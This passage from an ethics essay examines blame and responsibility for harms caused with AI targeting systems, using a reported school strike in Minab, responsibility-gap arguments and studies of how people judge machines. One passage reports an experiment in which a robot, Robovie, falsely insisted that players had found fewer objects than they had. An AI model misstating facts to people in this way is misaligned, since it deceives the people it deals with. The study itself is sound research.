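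On Sher's view, David is easier to blame than Alessandra, because no crisis distracted him and he had weeks to ask a simple question. But even someone who rejects Sher's view could blame David. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can be blameworthy for going ahead with an act they merely suspect may be wrong, since they have moral reason to hold back when they might do serious harm. Other philosophers think people can be blameworthy if they have the relevant belief, even if they don't have it in mind at the time. If only conscious thoughts counted, people could escape blame by not thinking. David surely knew that machines make mistakes, even if he was not thinking about it when he gave the order.

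An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by making sure people are aware of the risk. If David's screen had shown that nine in ten flags were wrong, he would have had to stop or continue recklessly.

### Refusing to measure

Suppose Clara not only avoids asking for the trial's results but also cancels the next trial so that nobody can tell her the error rate. This is wilful ignorance, which means avoiding a fact because one suspects what it is.

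Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. If Clara thinks it 90% likely that most flags are wrong, a court could treat her, like Bruno, as knowing it. If she thinks it only 20% likely, she is still reckless, because a 20% chance of killing thousands of innocent people is a very serious risk.

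The exception helps people who deceive themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susan, whose friends argue that nobody has a duty to pay taxes. She finds their arguments weak, but she wants to fit in, so she talks herself into agreeing while still unconsciously believing that she ought to pay. Some philosophers think this unconscious belief is enough to make her blameworthy, though a court would find it hard to prove. A commander with a favourite system might deceive himself in the same way.

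Whether wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge depends partly on the reason for it. If Clara would have gone ahead whatever the trial showed, she is no better than Bruno. If she cancelled the trial because a bad result would have made her stop, she cares about killing innocent people, but not enough to risk losing the system.

Armies can also avoid learning the results of an attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine decides. An army that never checks cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

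### The Hand formula

Not every missing check is a fault, because checks take time and money. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that an owner owes a precaution if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

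$$B < P \times L$$

The formula can be applied to a safeguard that The Decoder describes, an automated check of target lists against public services such as Google Maps that would send anomalies to a human reviewer. Suppose it costs $200 per target. One target in 10,000 is really a building full of civilians, the check would reveal 80% of these, and a strike on one would kill 150 people. If each life counts as $10 million, the loss is $1.5 billion. *P* here is the probability that the check prevents the loss, so

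$$P \times L = 0.00008 \times \$1{,}500{,}000{,}000 = \$120{,}000$$

The expected benefit of the check is 600 times its cost. Even if only one target in five million were such a building, the army would still be obliged to check.

Delay can change the result. If waiting for the check gives a mobile missile launcher a 5% chance of escaping and killing 20 people, the delay causes one death on average, a loss valued at $10 million, which is far more than $120,000. This problem rarely arises with buildings because they don't move.

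The answer also depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. An army that valued each foreign civilian at $10,000 would put the loss at $1.5 million and the expected benefit of a check at $120, so it would conclude that it did not owe a check that cost $200. Nothing in the formula prevents this. The formula also takes no account of who pays for the check and who might die without it, so it gives the same result whether the army is risking its own staff or children in another country who gain nothing from the war. The law of war requires armies to do everything feasible to verify a target, which leaves less room for such trade-offs.

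A deployer who has never measured *P* can also guess a convenient figure. The best answer is to apply the formula first to the decision whether to measure *P*. If a $50,000 trial has even a 1% chance of preventing one death, it is worth $100,000 at the higher price of a life, so the deployer should have run it. But the formula only identifies the care she owed. Clara and David both failed to take that care, and they differed in what they were aware of.

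### Ayres and Balkin's objective standard

Courts already struggle to establish what people were aware of, and an AI program may not be aware of anything. Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if the law requires an intention and the program has none, people might escape liability by having a program do what they would otherwise do themselves.

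They propose two remedies that courts already use for people and companies. The law could treat a program as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also judge the people who design, maintain and use the program by whether they took reasonable care, even where a person acting without a program would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage other people's money, using a program would not reduce that duty.

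Ayres and Balkin's main example is a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. An American politician who sues a journalist for such a story must show that the journalist knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule might deter people from speaking. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit will not silence it. Ayres and Balkin would therefore compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and ask whether its makers tested it, filtered its output and warned its users.

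By this standard Agnes, Bruno, Clara and David would all be liable, and Elena probably would not. No one would need to investigate what they were thinking, which greatly helps a victim who wants compensation but cannot get access to an army's internal messages.

But fear of lawsuits can discourage people from using a program, even if it cannot silence the program itself. A hospital might give up a cancer-screening program that misses fewer tumours than its doctors do, because a court might later find the hospital's checks inadequate. Ayres and Balkin could reply that reasonable care takes account of benefits as well as risks. They also suggest, for copyright, a safe harbour for companies that take specified steps to reduce the risk, and legislators could create a similar one for hospitals.

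A more serious objection is that the standard treats David like Agnes. That may be acceptable in a claim for damages, but it would be unfair to convict him of a crime that requires purpose just because he used software. He has a mind, and a court can ask what he intended. Ayres and Balkin accept something similar for people who publish a chatbot's false statements, since they would apply ordinary defamation law to them with some adjustments. The objective standard works best for compensation and regulation, but the older scale is still the better guide to punishment.

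### The school in Minab

Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet say with confidence whether the people behind the Minab school strike were reckless, negligent or blamelessly mistaken. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its review by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the attack.

The physical evidence is strong. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that the school was inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Just Security reports that missile fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit. Counts of the dead range from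 156 to 182, most of them children.

A White House spokesperson responded that the United States "does not target civilians", according to NPR (2026). No published evidence contradicts this denial of purpose, but it does not rule out recklessness or negligence.

Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg reported three causes in September 2026: outdated intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Each would involve different people and perhaps a different kind of fault.

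The outdated intelligence reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Iran's navy had not been among the agency's priorities, as Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* notes, so an analyst with thousands of entries to maintain might have had some excuse for missing one. The agency as a whole has a weaker excuse, because the wall had been there for about a decade and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, as Albergotti (2026) points out in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying it as a school. If a simple search would have caught the error, the failure looks negligent.

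The most serious allegation comes from CNN's sources, who say officials ignored warnings about old data for the sake of expediency. The New Arab reports that, according to these sources, the targeting platform itself displayed the warnings. If this is true, somebody was aware of the danger, and the fault was probably recklessness. The officials could answer that the warnings were about old data, not about a school, but anyone who approves strikes should know that targets are re-verified because they may no longer be military.

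Expediency is also a poor justification for striking a building without re-verifying it, since the building was not going to move. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. At half an hour per target, re-verifying the whole list would have taken about 500 hours, or three working days for 21 analysts. The officials would have a better defence if the platform had attached the same alert to nearly every target and they had stopped noticing it. They might then be negligent rather than reckless, and more of the blame would fall on whoever let the alerts become useless.

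The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026). But current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran. The officials who made the cuts may still be to blame for increasing the danger to civilians in general, even if the cuts made no difference in Minab. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff may not investigate the strike, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to learn from it.

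AI's role is the least clear. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and said the base would have come from a target list the military had built up over decades. Officials told the New York Times, in an article carried by the Oman Observer, that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Maven system helped identify priority targets across the campaign. The later accounts also mention over-reliance on AI.

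These accounts are compatible if people entered the wrong information and software then helped them act on it too quickly. Officers may have assumed that Maven would have noticed a school, or they may have had too many targets to examine each one. Either would be a human fault, and could have happened without the software misidentifying anything. Maven's skill at recognising objects has little bearing on a building that was already on an old list, though critics sometimes cite 2024 Pentagon figures, repeated by the Air Force Times, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%.

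More software might have saved the school. Albergotti writes that reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An improvement made after an accident does not prove that the earlier practice was negligent, but it makes it harder to argue that better checks were impossible.

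The crew who launched the missiles are probably the most like Elena. Ships fire Tomahawks from far away, and unless somebody had passed on the warnings, the crew would have had no reason to doubt the coordinates.

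## Whether anyone is left to blame

Elena, the commander whose supplier secretly gave her testers a better version of the system, was not to blame for the deaths, but the supplier was. Suppose her next supplier is honest. Trials show that after analysts have checked each flag, about one strike in 100 hits the wrong person, compared with three in 100 for soldiers doing the same job. Nobody knows how to build anything better. Everyone does their work properly, but a strike kills a shepherd. Perhaps nobody is to blame for his death. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case in which it seems that someone should answer for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

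### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) made the idea well known. Matthias holds that people are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. With an ordinary product, the manufacturer hands control to the user by explaining what the product will do. You are responsible if you burn down your house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so Matthias thinks that neither the maker nor the user controls it well enough to answer for everything it does. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift has to try things out to improve, and some of its trials will be mistakes.

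Another of Matthias's examples is closer to the shepherd's case. A program checks patients for lung cancer in places that have no pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false positives. He thinks they did the best they could and cannot justly be held responsible for a healthy patient's false diagnosis, as long as they made the program's limits clear.

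That may be right, but lack of control is not the reason, since they chose which kind of mistake the program would make more often. They could also estimate how many patients would get a false diagnosis, though not which ones. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against error, so we cannot use it to decide who is responsible for a particular one. But a drunk driver cannot predict whom he will hit either, and we still hold him responsible for the death because he chose to run the risk. If there is a gap in responsibility, it is for harms from risks that people were right to run.

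### Sparrow's trilemma

Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to them. Sparrow (2007) concludes in *Killer Robots* that armies may not use weapons that create such a gap in responsibility. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives cannot find out who killed them and why.

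Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and he considers whether to blame its designers, the commander or the machine itself. The designers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they can no more control what it learns than parents can control their grown-up children. The commander gave the aircraft its orders, but holding him responsible for its choice of targets is unfair if the aircraft really makes that choice itself. The machine cannot be responsible unless people can punish it, which Sparrow thinks requires that it can suffer. If it could suffer as people do, the army would have as much reason to protect it as to protect a soldier, and would gain nothing by sending it to war in a soldier's place. So the army must either hold no one responsible for the deaths or punish an officer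 for something he could not control.

This argument does not apply to the shepherd's death. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error, but knew the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway, perhaps in revenge for other robots. He accepts that a weapon that is merely unpredictable and sometimes kills people by accident may be enough like long-range artillery for the commander to be responsible for those deaths. Artillery commanders take responsibility for stray shells when they order their guns to fire. On that view Elena is responsible for the shepherd's death, whether or not she deserves blame.

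The step about the commander is doubtful even in Sparrow's own case. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, thinks it lets deployers off far too easily, because they know the weapon may do something unforeseen and still expose people to it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, compares the weapon with Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told an army mental health team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet he stayed on duty. His commanders did not order or want the crime, but Schieman holds them partly to blame because they kept an armed man in the field despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only legitimate targets. The comparison works well when a commander has ignored warnings, but Elena's only warning was the error rate.

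Leveringhaus also questions whether killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for it. On one common view, permissibility depends on whether the target has become liable to attack. That view could justify killing an enemy soldier with a machine that nobody answers for, but not killing the shepherd, who was not liable to attack.

### Child soldiers, bridges and a malaria drug

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller think this comparison counts against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. Nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. People are also responsible when their purpose is innocent, since it is negligent to hand a learner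 the car keys and let her drive off alone.

This is a good reply to Sparrow, but Kony and the careless driving teacher are both at fault. For cases where people have taken proper care, Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering, meaning how reliable a system ought to be. The right level depends on what the system costs to build, how valuable it is, how much harm its failures can be expected to do, and who will suffer that harm.

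Suppose a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector as well. If the engineer met a legal standard that was too lax, without reason to know it, the public may be responsible. But if the cause was rain so heavy that it could be expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

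With some products, a single failure reveals very little. The malaria drug mefloquine can cause hallucinations. Suppose it should do so in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets that standard, so doctors have to count cases across many patients. Among 100,000 patients, 110 cases could easily be due to chance, but 300 could not.

An army also has to count the system's mistakes. If Elena's system makes one mistake in its first 20 strikes, that is weak evidence against the promised rate of one in 100, because a system that good would make at least one mistake in 20 strikes about 18% of the time. Thirty mistakes in 1,000 strikes would be strong evidence that the true rate was higher than promised.

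The drug example also shows why Simpson and Müller distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy. The company knows that its drug will harm some patients, so it is responsible for the harm and may owe them compensation. But if the drug is valuable and as reliable as it ought to be, the company is not to blame for selling it. Similarly, Elena is responsible for the shepherd's death because she knowingly risked it, but she is not to blame if the risk was acceptable.

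The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that this reasoning would excuse soldiers as well. An army might train a battalion so well that it endangered fewer civilians than any before it, yet if one of its soldiers committed a war crime, we would still ask whether he deserved punishment. The objection holds for crimes, but most of us would excuse the same soldier for a reasonable mistake about a shepherd. It therefore limits the tolerance argument to honest errors, which are the only cases Elena needs it to cover.

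### A fair share of the risk

Almost by definition, nobody is to blame for the failures that a tolerance level allows. The level is the reliability that morality requires, and people do not deserve blame for failing to exceed it. Deciding where to set the level is harder, which is why Simpson and Müller treat the fair distribution of risk, rather than blame, as the central question.

A critic could say that a machine that kills people must be perfectly reliable, because the army keeps its own soldiers safe by shifting danger onto foreign civilians, who never agreed to it and seem to get nothing in return. Simpson and Müller compare this with a *Wind in the Willows* world where only Toads own cars and the other animals walk. Because the walkers bear the risk while the Toads get the benefit, someone is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian.

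Their answer depends on what would happen without the machines. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger. The table compares three ways of reducing that risk. The first two come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| | Risk of death | Expected deaths | Is anyone worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 | |
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | No |
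| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | Yes, a million people |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | No |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than the equal cut, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of everyone else, and those million could reasonably object. The unequal cut helps some people more than others but raises nobody's risk. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the unequal cut, because the army's soldiers escape the danger altogether and the civilians face less of it than they would from human troops.

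They therefore require that the machines pose less risk to civilians than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. Elena's system meets both conditions.

The comparison with human troops is the weak point. If the army would otherwise have sent soldiers to the shepherd's valley, the machines made him safer. But if it would have stayed at home to avoid losing soldiers, he would have faced no risk without the machines. Simpson and Müller admit that such weapons might make war too easy to start, but list this as a separate objection. It seems better to include it in the first condition, because the shepherd's family have no reason to care how many people a force that never came would have killed.

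### Who may set the level

Simpson and Müller say public authorities should test and license each type of weapon before any army uses it. Officials who fail to regulate are blameworthy for deaths that proper standards would have prevented. This arrangement makes sense for a bridge, since the people who drive over it can vote for the government that inspects it. In war, the government that sets the standards is usually also the one using the weapons, and it has to answer to its soldiers' parents but not to the civilians those weapons might kill.

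International organisations could be more neutral judges, and Simpson and Müller want them to hold badly governed states to account. But states that can block a treaty on autonomous weapons could presumably block a strict reliability standard too. Until someone neutral sets the standard, an army's statement that a death was within tolerance should carry about as much weight as a drug company's approval of its own drug. A lax official standard does not remove blame, because blame depends on the reliability that morality requires.

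The shepherd's family should therefore not have to take the army's word that nobody is to blame. They can fairly ask how often the system goes wrong, who measured this and what the analysts saw before the strike. If the answers show that everyone took proper care, it would be unjust to go on blaming Elena, though it may be too much to expect the family to stop.

Not knowing whom to blame can be a harm in itself. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of something that has happened to you. They cite Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in South Africa under apartheid. She told the country's truth commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." Her father had murderers, even if she could not name them, whereas the shepherd's family may have nobody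 to forgive, however much they learn.

Rebera and colleagues doubt that explanations are always enough, though a good one may help, and some people come to terms with a loss by putting it down to bad luck. They imagine an autonomous weapon that fires into a crowd because it calculates that a doubtful chance of killing an enemy leader is worth the civilian deaths. The victims' relatives might fully understand the calculation and still be unable to accept that anyone should be treated that way.

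### Regret, apology and repair

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Everyone who sees the accident will regret it, but the driver's regret is different because he is the one who killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that he could not have helped it, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily. A driver who feels agent-regret may also want to do something for the parents, though he knows nothing can make up for their loss.

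The operator who fired at the shepherd is the person most like the driver. The driver set out expecting to kill nobody, but Elena expected about one wrong death in every 100 strikes. She had time to set aside money for the victims' families and choose someone to investigate each death and visit the relatives. If she just tells the relatives that the error rate was within the limit, she sounds like the driver who accepts his friends' comfort too easily.

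Automation may make agent-regret rarer. If a drone selects its own targets, there is no operator to feel it, and the designers, analysts and commanders may all feel more like passengers in the lorry than like its driver. A state can still apologise and pay compensation. Leveringhaus cites the case of Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base without permission and was charged with murdering seventeen Afghan civilians in a shooting rampage. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A state could also compensate people harmed by the mistakes of a weapon it had ordered into use.

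The army could apologise for killing the shepherd, who had a right to live, without pretending that anyone was careless, though some people find it odd to apologise for something that was not their fault. Simpson and Müller borrow a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who holds that people infringe a right whenever they act against it, but violate it only if they ought not to have done so. If it was permissible to use the system, the army infringed the shepherd's right without violating it. This helps to explain why payment to his family would be owed to them rather than given as charity.

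The law could also make the army pay for every wrong death, whether or not anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller note that such a rule might save lives by giving armies a reason to improve their weapons, even where morality does not require perfection. Suppose a better sensor costs $5 million and would prevent ten wrong deaths. An army that had to pay $1 million for each death would save money by buying it. Imprisoning officers who were not at fault would give the public someone to blame, but it would also be the injustice that Sparrow warned about.

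### Could a machine deserve the blame?

The Gradient argues that some future machines could deserve blame. To work well among people, a robot would have to notice when they criticise it and change its behaviour. The article calls the state that would make it do this "machine guilt". The robot would represent that what it had done was wrong, and how wrong it was, and would revise its judgements accordingly. Part of the point of blaming people is to mark what they did as wrong and get them to acknowledge it. A robot that could respond in this way would therefore deserve blame within its own area of work, even if it felt no pain. People could then punish it, for example by disabling it in a way that expressed condemnation. Sparrow would object that this is not real punishment because the robot does not suffer. The article answers that we should be suspicious of any wish to punish that only suffering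 can satisfy.

There is something to this, since guilt also helps people correct their mistakes. But an engineer could presumably correct the robot just as well by adding pictures of shepherds to its training data, without condemning it. The article accepts that designers might build robots that improve without punishment, and it is hard to see what blame would add in that case. The earlier objection from Porter and colleagues, that machines cannot choose to act otherwise, also still stands. People who resent someone for hurting them usually want that person to see what they have done and care about it, and a change in the robot's settings does not show that it cares.

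Even if machines could deserve blame, there would still be no one to blame in the shepherd's case. A machine that mistook him for a soldier on good evidence would have the same excuse as a human operator. Blaming machines would help most in the case of Sparrow's aircraft, which had detected that its victims were surrendering.

### How people judge machines

People may blame machines whatever philosophers decide. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie ran a game. Players had to find seven objects, but however many they found, Robovie insisted they had found only five. Afterwards 65% of the players held it at least partly accountable, though nobody said the same of a vending machine. Hidden experimenters were controlling Robovie, but 71% of the players had believed it was acting by itself.

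*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison of this kind. It gave 5,904 people in the United States short stories about harmful or controversial acts. Participants were randomly assigned to read that a person or a machine had committed the act, and about 150 to 200 people read each version of a story. In most of the stories, participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the act was, and the researchers used these ratings to predict wrongness on a scale from 0 to 1.

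| Change in the story | Rise in wrongness: machine | Rise in wrongness: human |
|---|---|---|
| From no harm to extreme harm, when the act is unintended | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| From unintended to fully intended, when the harm is extreme | 0.14 | 0.35 |

These figures come from one version of the researchers' model. The researchers summarise the pattern by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In accidents, such as a car crash caused by a falling tree, participants were more forgiving of a human driver than of a self-driving car. In stories about unfair hiring, they judged humans more harshly than machines.

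In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, published in 2022, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of hiring. More than 3,900 people from Canada, Norway and the United States took part, according to the blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, apparently because they thought the algorithm had no prejudiced motive. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated. Companies got less praise when an algorithm, rather than their staff, reduced inequality.

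Other results are harder to reconcile. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that when one AI system behaved immorally, people thought worse of AI systems in general, but when a human assistant did, they thought worse only of other assistants. The same paper cites Stuart and Kneer, who found people less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one, perhaps because a bad outcome makes them look for a human culprit. If so, innocent engineers could be blamed. The philosopher John Danaher has warned that people who want to punish someone for a robot's mistake may pick a scapegoat.

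All these findings have limitations. Hidalgo and colleagues used imaginary stories and only American participants, and their model assumes that ratings of harm and intention don't depend on who did the deed, which they admit is false. When they repeated an earlier experiment in which people had blamed robots for refusing to sacrifice one miner to save four, they found only a slight effect that could have been due to chance. The main experiments also date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had much experience of AI systems that act by themselves, so attitudes may have changed.

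Better data would still not show who deserves blame. Hidalgo and colleagues say that they describe how people judge machines, not how people should judge them. A woman who loses a job because of a biased algorithm is no better off because the algorithm had no motive, and the managers who chose it may have known about the bias. If the public is less angry with them than with a sexist recruiter, they may have found a way to discriminate with fewer consequences for themselves.
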